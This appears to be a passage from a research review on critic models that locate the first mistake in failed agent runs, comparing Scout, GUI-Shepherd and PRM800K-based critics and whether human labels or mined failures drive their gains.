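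On the full benchmark, the best of six leading general-purpose models found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Scout did better than general-purpose models on a held-out set. When Scout chose among several runs of the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computer-use tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on 500 coding tasks. On biology tasks, which it had never trained on, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. A fairly small set of good labels can therefore produce a useful critic that transfers to new work. But these comparisons are with models that had no such training, not with a similar critic trained on automatic labels or mined failures.

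*GUI-Shepherd* trained a critic for phone agents on 52,000 human-annotated interactions. Rewards from this critic still worked less well than rewards based on the known correct actions, so human annotation didn't remove the decision boundary's errors either. This project also lacks a matching critic trained on mined failures.

In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that a critic trained on human labels from PRM800K was much better at finding errors than one trained on continuation labels. Some of this advantage may come from mining hard negatives rather than from the human labels, because most of PRM800K consists of wrong solutions that a critic had confidently rated as correct.
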